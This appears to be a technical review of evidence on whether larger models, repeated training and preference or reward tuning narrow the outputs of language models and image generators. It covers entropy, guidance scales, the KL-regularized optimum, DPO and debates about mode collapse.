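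Image generators show a similar gap. Among models that generate pictures from class labels, the best, DiT-XL-2, scored 50 and an older one, BigGAN, scored 17, compared with 54 for real photographs. Among models that generate pictures from captions, the best, SDXL, scored 30, compared with 41 for real photographs. These models differ in design and training as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

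### How a model can be too spread out and too narrow

Length explains part of the disagreement. Errors accumulate and entropy rises over 1,024 tokens, but two tokens are too few for this to happen. Length can't explain all of it, because Zucchet and Linderman's equation implies that a model's average entropy is at least that of its training data even for a single token.

The rest comes from what each measure counts. Suppose people continue a sentence in ten equally common ways, which gives an entropy of 2.30. A model gives one of these a probability of 0.4 and spreads the other 0.6 evenly over 60 unusual continuations. Its entropy is 3.13, so by that measure it is more spread out than people. Another common measure, one divided by the sum of the squared probabilities, gives more weight to common outputs. It falls from 10 for people to 6 for the model. If the 60 unusual continuations also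 resemble one another, a similarity-based score like Wu and Farnia's falls further.

*Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) found that, over a range of sampling temperatures, models trained repeatedly on generated text used fewer distinct words, while their most common word became less dominant. A change in one diversity score therefore can't show that a model has become narrower in every sense.

A temperature test also suggests that the gap isn't simply a lack of randomness. Wu and Farnia had to raise OLMo's temperature to about 1.9 to match the training text's score. At that temperature, more of the output fell outside the range of the training continuations, and a separate language model assigned it a lower probability than the real text.

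Some of the gap may come from the experiment's design. The training continuations follow the openings of paragraphs from anywhere in a document, but the model receives those openings without the preceding text, as if they began a document. If documents begin in fewer ways than their later paragraphs do, even a perfect model's outputs would look too narrow in this comparison.

### Direct comparisons across sizes

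Neither study shows that base models' outputs narrow as the models grow. In Cao and colleagues' data, larger models' outputs are about as spread out as smaller ones' on text, and closer to calibrated on code. In Wu and Farnia's data, the shortfall for the Pythia models, which share a corpus, goes from 8% to 11% to 10% as size rises about sevenfold. With only three models, a small trend could easily go undetected. Neither study varies the number of training tokens or passes over the data while keeping model size fixed, and neither counts behaviors that matter for alignment, such as refusing or asking for clarification.

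Other comparisons conflict. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) generally found that, within model families, the larger models' outputs varied more in meaning, for both code and ordinary language, but slightly less in wording for ordinary language. It attributes part of this to quality, since its main score is higher for models whose varied outputs are also good. It also found that a smaller model may produce more distinct programs for the same amount of computation, because each sample takes less of it. That matters to a developer who plans to search for a rare behavior by drawing many samples.

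*NoveltyBench* (2025) found that larger models gave better single answers but less varied sets of answers. However, it tested leading chat models, and tuning also has a large effect on diversity. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), an embedding-based diversity score fell by 62% between a base model and a version fine-tuned for reasoning, while a change in sampling settings lowered the base model's score by only 11%. If developers tune their larger models more heavily, a comparison of chat models will show less varied outputs from the larger ones even when the base models are equally varied.

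Scale alone doesn't determine a base model's entropy. Wu and colleagues trained models of 1 to 20 billion parameters with modified loss functions that rewarded the actual next token more or less strongly than cross-entropy does. After pretraining, the models had similar prediction error but clearly different entropy. Entropy equals loss only under ordinary cross-entropy, so a developer can change the loss function to make a model of the same size broader or more concentrated.

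### Repeated passes over the same data

Once a model has memorized its training examples over many passes, its loss is much lower on them than on new examples, and its entropy on them falls with the training loss. If it is just as confident on new problems, it will be too sure of wrong answers.

*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* shows this happening in supervised fine-tuning. Its main experiment trained the Llama 3 8B base model on 12,000 mathematics problems with only their final answers, then tested it on 500 other problems.

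| Passes over the data | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Success on the first try rose with every pass, while success over 256 or more tries fell. Some successes over thousands of attempts at a bare answer are lucky guesses, but lucky guessing is less likely to explain the fall at 16 attempts. The same pattern appeared in the 70-billion-parameter version.

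Early in the first pass through the training data, training on problems of any difficulty improved the model's success over many attempts. By the end of that pass, further training on the easiest problems reduced that success the most, because the model already solved them and the training mainly made it more confident.

The effect was much milder when the training examples included worked reasoning. Success over 64 attempts rose from 51.2% after one training pass to 61.7% after three, then fell to 60.9% after five. There are many ways to reason toward an answer, so confidence in any one final answer grew more slowly.

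The remedy was to replace the usual loss for an answer of probability $p$ with

$$-\ln\left(1-(1-p)^N\right),$$

which is low as long as the model is likely to produce the answer at least once in $N$ attempts. Once $p$ is well above $1/N$, the example has almost no further influence. On the problems with worked reasoning and $N=64$, this raised success over 64 attempts after five passes to 64.3%, while first-try success fell from 9.9% to 7.8%. Repetition can thus narrow a model, but a developer can limit the damage without using less data.

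These experiments repeat a small set of questions that each have one correct answer. Pretraining uses far more varied text, so the results support a warning about repeating data, but not about larger models or corpora.

### Late training on curated data

Mid-training on cleaner, more selective text could narrow a model because that text contains fewer kinds of behavior. Cao and colleagues suggest that such a stage, with "higher quality and less diverse data", explains why the newer families in their study become better calibrated as model size increases. They present this as speculation because the developers of three of the four families haven't published the details of their training. Wu and colleagues included a mid-training stage but compared losses rather than data mixtures, so their results don't isolate the effect of the data.

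Fortier, Chen and West (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* They asked three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to complete metaphors. Given a plain opening, Llama 3.1 compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the same opening followed a cheerful assistant's greeting, the model compared time to a river in 87% of completions. Qwen3 began repeating a few metaphors with less prompting than the other models. The researchers think this may be because its pretraining included more instruction-style text, but they didn't examine the training data to check.

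How narrow the outputs are in this experiment depends on the prompt. The same model that almost always produces "river" after a greeting still produces the rubber band metaphor when there is no greeting, so a developer can still get the other metaphors by sampling with a different prompt.

Fortier and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning could add metaphors that the model did not already use often. They trained the Llama model on about 1,000 examples, including one metaphor for each of five topics. When that metaphor used the model's most common comparison for the topic, the comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of later outputs. The figure was 1% to 12% when the metaphor used the model's sixth most common comparison. The model did not learn comparisons to food, such as time as a sandwich, from a single example, but it did learn the sandwich metaphor when the training set included five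 to seven copies of it.

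## Whether larger image generators have narrower outputs

Most studies since 2024 have found that newer and larger image generators produce less varied images when a prompt leaves details open. These findings support the narrowing premise better than the evidence on base language models does. But developers also changed much more than size between models, and some of those changes reduce variety in a model of any size.

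### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model starts from noise and removes some of it at each of a few dozen steps until a picture remains. A flow model, the more recent kind, predicts a direction in which to move the image, and the program follows it from noise to picture. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) explains that with the usual sampling method, the prompt and the starting noise fully determine the result. All the variety among pictures for one prompt therefore comes from the noise, and a model is narrow if it turns many different samples of starting noise into similar pictures.

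Most of these models also rely on classifier-free guidance. The network learns to draw both with and without a prompt, and the program combines the two predictions. Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*, write the combination as

$$\lambda\, g(z,p) + (1-\lambda)\, g(z,\varnothing),$$

where $g$ is the model, $z$ the noise, $p$ the prompt, $\varnothing$ an empty prompt and $\lambda$ the guidance scale. At $\lambda=1$ only the prompted prediction counts. At $\lambda=7.5$, a common setting, the program multiplies the prompted prediction by 7.5 and subtracts 6.5 times the unprompted one, which exaggerates whatever difference the prompt made.

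The pictures then match the prompt better but vary less. Suppose that without guidance 60% of the cookies a model draws are round and 40% are star-shaped, and that the two shapes are equally common when there is no prompt. In an idealized calculation, guidance raises the ratio of round to star-shaped cookies to the power $\lambda$, so at $\lambda = 7.5$ about 95% of the cookies are round. Real samplers follow this only approximately. A developer can undo the effect by lowering the scale, without changing the model's parameters.

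### Less variety in newer models

Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, gave the first clear statement of an inverse relation between size and diversity. Their method looks only at attributes that the prompt leaves open. A language model writes six prompts that mention a cookie, say, without giving its shape. Three are ordinary and three are odd, such as a cookie in a volcano crater. The image model draws 100 pictures for each prompt, and GPT-4o reads the shape off each picture. The score is the entropy of the answers divided by its largest possible value:

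$$\frac{H}{\log_2 |V|},$$

where $V$ is the set of possible shapes. It is 0 if every cookie is round and 1 if all shapes are equally common. With five possible shapes, 98% round cookies and an even split among the rest, it is about 0.08.

Rassin and colleagues scored 12 models on 100 concepts, with about four attributes each and 60,000 pictures per model.

| Models, in order | Scores |
|---|---|
| DeepFloyd M, L, XL | 0.64, 0.62, 0.61 |
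| Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.4, 2.1, XL, 3 | 0.64, 0.64, 0.63, 0.59, 0.47 |
| SDXL-LCM, SDXL-Turbo (faster versions of Stable Diffusion XL) | 0.58, 0.52 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, FLUX.1-dev | 0.48, 0.47 |

Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between size and diversity was -0.84. Rassin and colleagues make no causal claim, because the models also differ in data and design. The DeepFloyd models come closest to a comparison of size alone, and their diversity scores fall by only 0.03. The largest drop comes with Stable Diffusion 3. The tested version has 2 billion parameters, yet it scored the same as FLUX.1-dev, which has 12 billion.

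They attribute the low scores to training captions. People rarely write "yellow banana", so pictures captioned "banana" show mostly yellow ones, and a model that imitates them will draw yellow bananas. To test this, they collected real captions that leave an attribute open. The pictures paired with those captions scored 0.64 to 0.65, and three Stable Diffusion models given the same captions scored 0.62 to 0.68. So the models were about as varied as their data, as the theory of imitation predicts. However, the three models were versions 1.1, 1.4 and 2.1, which are among the most varied of the 12. The captions can explain why all the scores are fairly low, but this test doesn't show why later models score lower.

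Astolfi and colleagues compared four Stable Diffusion models on realism, consistency with the prompt and diversity. They tried many guidance scales for every model except XL-Turbo and kept the Pareto front, the results where no score can improve without another getting worse. The findings for the other three models therefore don't depend on one choice of guidance. The XL versions were less varied than versions 1.5 and 2.1 but more realistic and more consistent with the prompt. All four models were trained on about 2 billion images, so the loss of variety did not come from a larger dataset.

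These models are now old, and measurements from 2025 conflict. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) separately measures what a model draws by default and what it can draw on request. The default variety score fell from 0.815 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 1.5 billion parameters, to 0.785 for FLUX.1-dev, the largest of the four models tested. The two larger models were better at drawing an attribute that the prompt asked for, though FLUX.1-dev was not the best. For example, all four models drew mostly passenger planes when the prompt said only "airplane", but Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew military ones when asked. A developer who wants these rarer pictures as examples for tuning can therefore get them by changing the prompt.

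*Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) found that diversity had improved in newer models. Human raters counted how many kinds of a named attribute appeared in each set of eight pictures, then compared sets from five models. The newer Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 ranked highest, while the older Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 did not significantly beat any other model. The study included none of the early Stable Diffusion models that did well in the other comparisons. Counting kinds also ignores how evenly they occur. Seven round cookies and one star count as two kinds, as do four of each, but the seven-to-one set has much lower entropy.

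### What else changed along with size

Guidance alone can produce differences in variety as large as those between models. Teotia and colleagues used a guidance scale of 7.5 for all four models in their main comparison, then varied it for one model with 1.9 billion parameters. Raising the scale from 2.0 to 7.5 lowered that model's default variety from 0.839 to 0.802, a larger drop than the gap between the smallest and largest models. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) measured the effect of guidance with pass@k. Strong guidance raised success on the first try, but the advantage shrank with more tries and eventually reversed.

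Distillation, which trains a copy to produce in a few steps what the original produces in dozens, also narrows some models. It makes a model faster rather than larger. Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.59 on GRADE, and its distilled versions scored 0.58 and 0.52. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* found that distilled models often did better than their originals over a few tries but worse over many. How much worse they did depended on the training objective, so a developer can choose a method that preserves more variety.

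The effects of curated data and aesthetic tuning (further training on attractive pictures) are harder to separate, because none of these studies varies either one while holding size fixed. Teotia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between the balance of attributes in one model's training images and in its outputs, so a narrower selection of images would probably narrow the outputs too. Aesthetic tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Stable Diffusion 2.1 had also gone through it and had the highest default variety of the four models in their main comparison.

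Newer models can still produce some of the variety missing from their usual outputs. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) got more varied images from two of them, Qwen-Image and Sana-1.5, by changing only the sampling procedure, and the images matched their prompts about as well as before.

These studies support the claim that the default outputs of successive image generators became narrower, at least from the early Stable Diffusion models to FLUX.1-dev. They give little reason to think that model size or the amount of imitation data caused this.

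### Why reward tuning reduces variety

Developers can tune image generators with reinforcement learning much as they tune language models, often with a reward model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, start from the distribution that best balances the reward $r$ against the KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(x\mid p) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid p)\, e^{r(x,p)/\beta}.$$

Suppose two pictures are equally likely under the base model and score 0.8 and 0.7. With $\beta = 0.1$, the higher-scoring one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. With $\beta = 0.01$, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the distribution approaches a Dirac delta, with all the probability on the single highest-scoring picture.

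The training process adds to the problem. The model learns from pictures it has just drawn, and the KL penalty acts only on those, so it can't bring back a kind of picture that has stopped appearing. Zhang and Liu describe a further limitation of flow models. The amount of noise is fixed, so tuning can't make the model search more widely when every attempt fails. Tuning changes only where the network sends the noise, and raising the probability of one good picture tends to pull nearby starting points toward it.

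Liu and colleagues propose a remedy called DRIFT. It builds on GRPO, a common method that generates a group of pictures for each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. DRIFT generates twice as many pictures as it needs and trains on a cluster of similar ones, whose rewards vary less. It also adds random noise to the encoded prompt during training and gives a bonus to pictures that differ from the rest of their group.

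The table shows results for tuning with PickScore, a model of human preferences. Distance is the average difference between pictures, as measured by DreamSim, a visual similarity metric. Recall is roughly how much of the base model's range remains.

| Method | SD 1.5: reward | Distance | Recall | SD 3.5 Medium: reward | Distance | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.27 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
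| GRPO | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| GARDO | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

GARDO and DiverseGRPO are other methods designed to preserve variety. DRIFT beats both on reward and variety here, so some of the usual loss of variety is avoidable. It still loses about a quarter of the base model's distance score and most of its recall. The distance column also makes DRIFT look better than it is, because its bonus uses DreamSim. On recall for Stable Diffusion 1.5, DRIFT is barely ahead of GRPO with a KL penalty. With a different reward model, DiverseGRPO kept more variety than DRIFT on one of the four measures.

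Some of the lost variety is harmless, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also makes fewer kinds of mistake. But Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, found that the correct pictures also became more alike. By his measure, 32 pictures for one prompt contained 4.3 clearly different ones before tuning and 3.1 after.

### Whether tuning produces pictures the base model could not

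None of these studies shows that reward tuning produced a picture the base model could not produce. Sampling can't show this, because a base model could fail any number of times and still have a very small chance of success. Zhang and Liu and Bhatnagar do show tuned models succeeding regularly where more than a hundred attempts by the base model all fail.

Both studied a public version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that its developers had tuned with Flow-GRPO, which adapts GRPO to flow models. The reward came from an object detector that checks whether a picture contains the requested objects in the requested numbers, colors and positions. Zhang and Liu generated 32 pictures for each of 553 prompts that were not in the tuning data.

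| Skill | Base pass@1 | Base pass@32 | Tuned pass@1 | Tuned pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 50% | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Counting | 55% | 99% | 94% | 100% |
| Colors | 71% | 96% | 89% | 97% |
| A color for each of two objects | 37% | 90% | 79% | 98% |
| Position | 16% | 69% | 94% | 100% |

For the first three skills, tuning sharpens the model by making success more frequent on prompts that the base model could already solve within 32 tries. But for position, the base model failed all 32 attempts on 31 prompts, including ones as ordinary as "a cup left of an umbrella", and the tuned model solved these 93% of the time. The base model still hadn't solved 11 of them after 128 attempts, and the tuned model solved those 92% of the time.

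Zhang and Liu think the base model gives too little weight to position words in general, and that success on some position prompts changes parameters that all such prompts share. This would explain why the model improves even on prompts where it never succeeded. They tested this by tuning on position prompts that left out 20 kinds of object. After 78,000 training pictures, success on previously unsolved prompts reached 45% when both objects had appeared in training and 14% when neither had. The improvement carried over only weakly to new objects, and the result comes from a single training run.

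Bhatnagar had people check the pictures. With up to 128 tries on each of 398 new prompts, the tuned model solved 20 that the base model didn't, and the base model solved 3 that the tuned model didn't. When the base model got 1,024 tries at those 20, it solved ten. Most of the other ten combined a position with unusual colors, such as a green laptop left of a pink pizza. The base model may still be able to solve those ten, since no success in 1,024 tries is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%, and the checkers may have missed some correct pictures because they looked only at those that automatic judges had passed.

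These results weaken the narrowing argument's second premise, that tuning mostly reweights outputs the model already produces. A behavior too rare to sample in one situation can become common if tuning rewards it in related situations where the model sometimes succeeds.

The KL penalty can still prevent a model from learning a behavior, as Cha and Cho warned. When asked for "a purple bear", the base model drew a purple toy every time, which the detector counted as a teddy bear. Tuning with the penalty didn't change this. A version tuned without the penalty drew the animal every time, but its pictures for each prompt became nearly identical in composition, and its success rate on "a white sandwich" fell to 3%, from 28% in the base model.

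## How preference tuning reweights a model's outputs

The formula Liu and colleagues used for the best possible tuned image generator also applies to language models. It is the most exact version of the premise that tuning mostly reweights what a model already produces.

### The optimum of reward minus penalty

For a single prompt, preference tuning maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

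The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence from the frozen reference model. Because $r(y)=\beta\ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two combine into

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, since it need not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum $Z$ turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

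The second equation appears as an exact identity in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026). $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. It multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula, which several groups had already derived, as a way of updating beliefs. In this interpretation, the reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the tuned model is the posterior. Korbak et al. wanted to explain why the penalty matters. Without it, the best model puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward, or on several outputs if they tie, even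 if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

Korbak and colleagues also note that a developer can approximate such a posterior without any training, by sampling from the reference model and discarding unwanted outputs. Suppose that one output in 1,000 shows a wanted behavior, that its reward is 1 higher than that of any other output, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. A program that keeps every wanted output and one in 22,000 of the others reproduces $\pi^*$ exactly, but it needs about 960 draws for each output it keeps. A perfectly tuned model would produce the same distribution with one draw per output.

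Direct methods have the same optimum. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_1)-r(y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Solving the formula above for the reward gives

$$r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\ln Z.$$

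Since $Z$ is the same for both answers, it drops out of the difference. Training can then fit the preferences directly with the loss

$$-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. This needs no new samples during training.

### How far a rare behavior can rise

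Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward advantage of 1 means that people prefer a behavior in 73% of comparisons. If asking for clarification has this advantage over everything else the model does with a given prompt, tuning to the optimum multiplies the odds of asking by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 148 at $\beta=0.2$, 22,000 at 0.1 and 485 million at 0.05.

| Probability before tuning | After, $\beta=0.2$ | After, $\beta=0.1$ | After, $\beta=0.05$ |
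|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 13% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 2% | 99.8% |

The change is abrupt because the reward gain and the penalty are of similar size. A model that always asked would incur a penalty of $\beta\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the behavior's probability in the reference model. At $\beta=0.1$, the penalty is 0.69 for the more common behavior, which is less than the reward gain, and 1.38 for the rarer one, which is more than the gain.

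Lowering $\beta$ to 0.05 removes that obstacle, but the behavior still has to appear in the samples. In 100,000 samples, a behavior with probability 0.000001 has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once, while one with probability 0.001 appears about 100 times. If the behavior never appears, the reward cannot reinforce it, and training will not find the optimum in the table. So if more imitation did make a behavior a thousand times rarer, it would hinder tuning mainly by making the behavior less likely to be sampled. A developer can change $\beta$ in one line, but drawing a thousand times as many samples takes far more compute.

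The same arithmetic limits how thoroughly tuning can remove bad behavior. Huang points out in an informal note, *Characterizing Output Distribution Shift under Preference Tuning under the Bradley-Terry Model*, that with finite rewards, every output that was possible before tuning stays possible afterward. If the reference model gives a harmful answer in 20% of attempts at one prompt, the answer's reward is 1 lower than that of the other answers, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimally tuned model gives it in about one in 88,000 attempts. But if someone finds a prompt to which the reference model gives the harmful answer 99.9% of the time, the tuned model still gives it in about 4% of attempts.

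### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats every prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them. Rewarding clarification on prompts where it is common can therefore make it common on prompts where it almost never occurred, as happened with the position prompts for image generators. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on generalization error that halves when the training data quadruples, assuming a linear reward model and data that cover the relevant features.

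Training can also use examples that the model didn't generate. The reference model in RLHF is usually the model after SFT, and SFT on written examples may already have made a one-in-a-million behavior common. The pairs for DPO can contain answers from a different model. When the model that produced the pairs isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first train the reference model on the preferred answers, which makes those answers more likely before preference tuning begins.

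Some developers drop the penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes setting $\beta=0$ as common in reinforcement learning on tasks that can be checked automatically. The penalty has drawn more interest where a model could exploit flaws in a learned reward. Lambert cautions that the formula therefore doesn't cover all results from RLVR, but adds that training on a model's own samples still favors solutions close to the starting model. Even with a penalty, training may never reach the optimum. In the construction by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, the model almost stopped producing the best response while the average reward kept rising.

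A very narrow reference model can also make training fail. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tests this on a reference policy for continuous actions. The experiment fixed the policy's average actions at a level that achieved 60% of the best performance and varied only how widely its actions spread around that average. As the spread approached zero, the KL term and the gradients exploded, and learning slowed or stopped.

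The way the KL penalty grows supports the narrowing argument, at least for continuous actions. For two bell curves of equal width whose centers differ by a fixed amount, making both ten times narrower multiplies the KL divergence by 100. A language model's penalty grows much more slowly. Making a behavior a thousand times rarer, from a probability of 0.001 to 0.000001, only doubles the KL penalty for always producing it.

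### Reweighting and new capabilities

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use the formula to argue that the usual contrast between SFT as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery is too coarse. They borrow the idea of free energy from physics, where a system settles into a balance between low energy and high entropy. In tuning, the corresponding quantity is

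$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[E(y)]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

and training lowers it. For reinforcement learning, the energy $E$ is the negative reward, which gives back the formula above. For SFT, they work backward from the demonstrations and obtain

$$E_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y)=-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{demo}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)},$$

so an answer has low energy if it is more common in the demonstrations than in the reference model's outputs. Both methods reweight the same distribution, and they differ in where the signal comes from.

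Li and Liu then ask whether a behavior lies within the model's "accessible support", meaning what it can practically produce with limited sampling, search and training. In their terms, elicitation makes an accessible behavior more reliable, even one that appeared only once in many samples, while capability creation extends what the model can reach. They place some long reasoning and multistep tool use near the boundary, because success depends on a chain of unlikely intermediate steps that ordinary sampling seldom completes. In their view, reward can solve that problem when combined with search, credit for partial progress or new information from tools, but not on its own.

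If reinforcement learning beats SFT on ordinary demonstrations, the advantage may come from finding rare successes rather than from the training method. For a fairer comparison, Li and Liu would compare reinforcement learning with SFT on samples that a reward or an automatic check had already selected.

Their argument is conceptual, without experiments, and they concede that accessible support has no single estimator. A behavior with probability 0.000001 will probably not appear in 100,000 samples but will almost certainly appear in ten million, so whether tuning "only reweights" depends partly on the sampling budget. Their account of SFT fails only when the reference probability is zero, which softmax prevents. If a behavior appears in half the demonstrations and one in a million of the model's outputs, the logarithm in the energy is about 13, which is large but finite. SFT can train on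 that behavior without sampling it, so low coverage is a much smaller problem for behaviors that a developer can write down.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

An older argument for the reweighting premise is that tuning can work with little data. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 prompt-response pairs. They took 750 pairs from online forums and similar sources and wrote most of the rest themselves, in the uniform style of a helpful assistant. On 300 test prompts, human raters judged the model's responses at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned with RLHF, in 65%. Zhou and colleagues took this as strong support for their hypothesis that alignment mostly teaches format.

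Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples concerned harmful or malicious requests. The tuned model still responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit.

Raters who choose the better answer may reward style more than ability. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) separated the two by examining errors on math and multi-step questions. Style and format improvements leveled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more data, roughly as a power law. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly objects that studies with few examples show only that superficial methods work to a degree. It defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain by retraining only its output layer, and found that this knowledge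 was not enough for good performance on reasoning tasks.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer these objections by measuring how performance rises with the length of the program that adapts the model. On school mathematics problems, their unadapted base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about the length of a short paragraph, raised a 32-billion-parameter model to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer ones hardly improved on that. But a 3-billion-parameter model needed 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score. After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference, although the post-training data included training examples for the same test.

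The hypothesis therefore holds for a large share of performance on some tasks, but less well for the remainder. The mathematics result also shows how much a base model's ordinary samples can understate the abilities that a little tuning brings out. These studies do not test whether more pretraining makes a model harder to align, because they measure how little it takes to adapt a given model, and all three base models in the last study had extensive pretraining.

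### Why the best tuned model can be narrow

Rafailov and colleagues and Korbak and colleagues both credit the KL penalty with preserving variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every possible action a probability above zero, and presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same formula. Both proofs are right, because a probability can be above zero and still far too small to matter.

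GX-Chen and colleagues compare two outputs. The normalizing constant cancels, which leaves

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

If two outputs are initially equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then with a KL penalty weight of $\beta=0.001$, reportedly a common setting, the higher-reward output becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.1 means that people prefer the better answer 52.5% of the time. If annotators even slightly preferred conventional phrasing, tuning with a weak penalty could make the model's phrasing nearly uniform.

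A weak penalty removes variety among good answers, but it also helps a rare behavior whose reward is higher. In one simulation, a common output earned a reward of 0.75, and an output that was initially about one-seventh as likely earned 1.0. The formula predicts that the preference flips to the rarer output once $\beta$ falls below about 0.13, and in the simulation it flipped between 0.15 and 0.10.

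When two outputs earn the same reward, the optimum keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. Such ties are usual in RLVR, where every correct answer earns 1. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity because they want all good outputs to have high probability. But tuning can still make a rare correct answer easier to sample. If a model gives one correct answer 9% of the time, another 0.6% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise, the optimum with a weak penalty gives the correct answers about 94% and 6% of the time. The rarer one is still 15 times less likely than the other, but it is ten times as common as before tuning. Korbak and colleagues' worry about collapse onto a single best output does not apply to such ties.

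*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead attributes mode collapse to the direction of the KL divergence that training minimizes. Reverse KL averages over the model's own outputs, so a model can miss one cluster of good outputs with little penalty if it fits another well. Forward KL averages over the target's outputs, so it penalizes the model for any it misses. *SAGE* (2026) likewise argues that tuning with a reverse KL penalty sharpens common modes and suppresses rare ones.

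GX-Chen and colleagues had already argued in 2025 that this intuition comes from models too simple to fit the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible model can match both peaks under either divergence. They also show that switching to a forward KL penalty changes the optimum but still preserves the ratio between equally rewarded outputs. The dispute isn't settled, and Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that the type of divergence is a neglected way to preserve diversity in RLVR.

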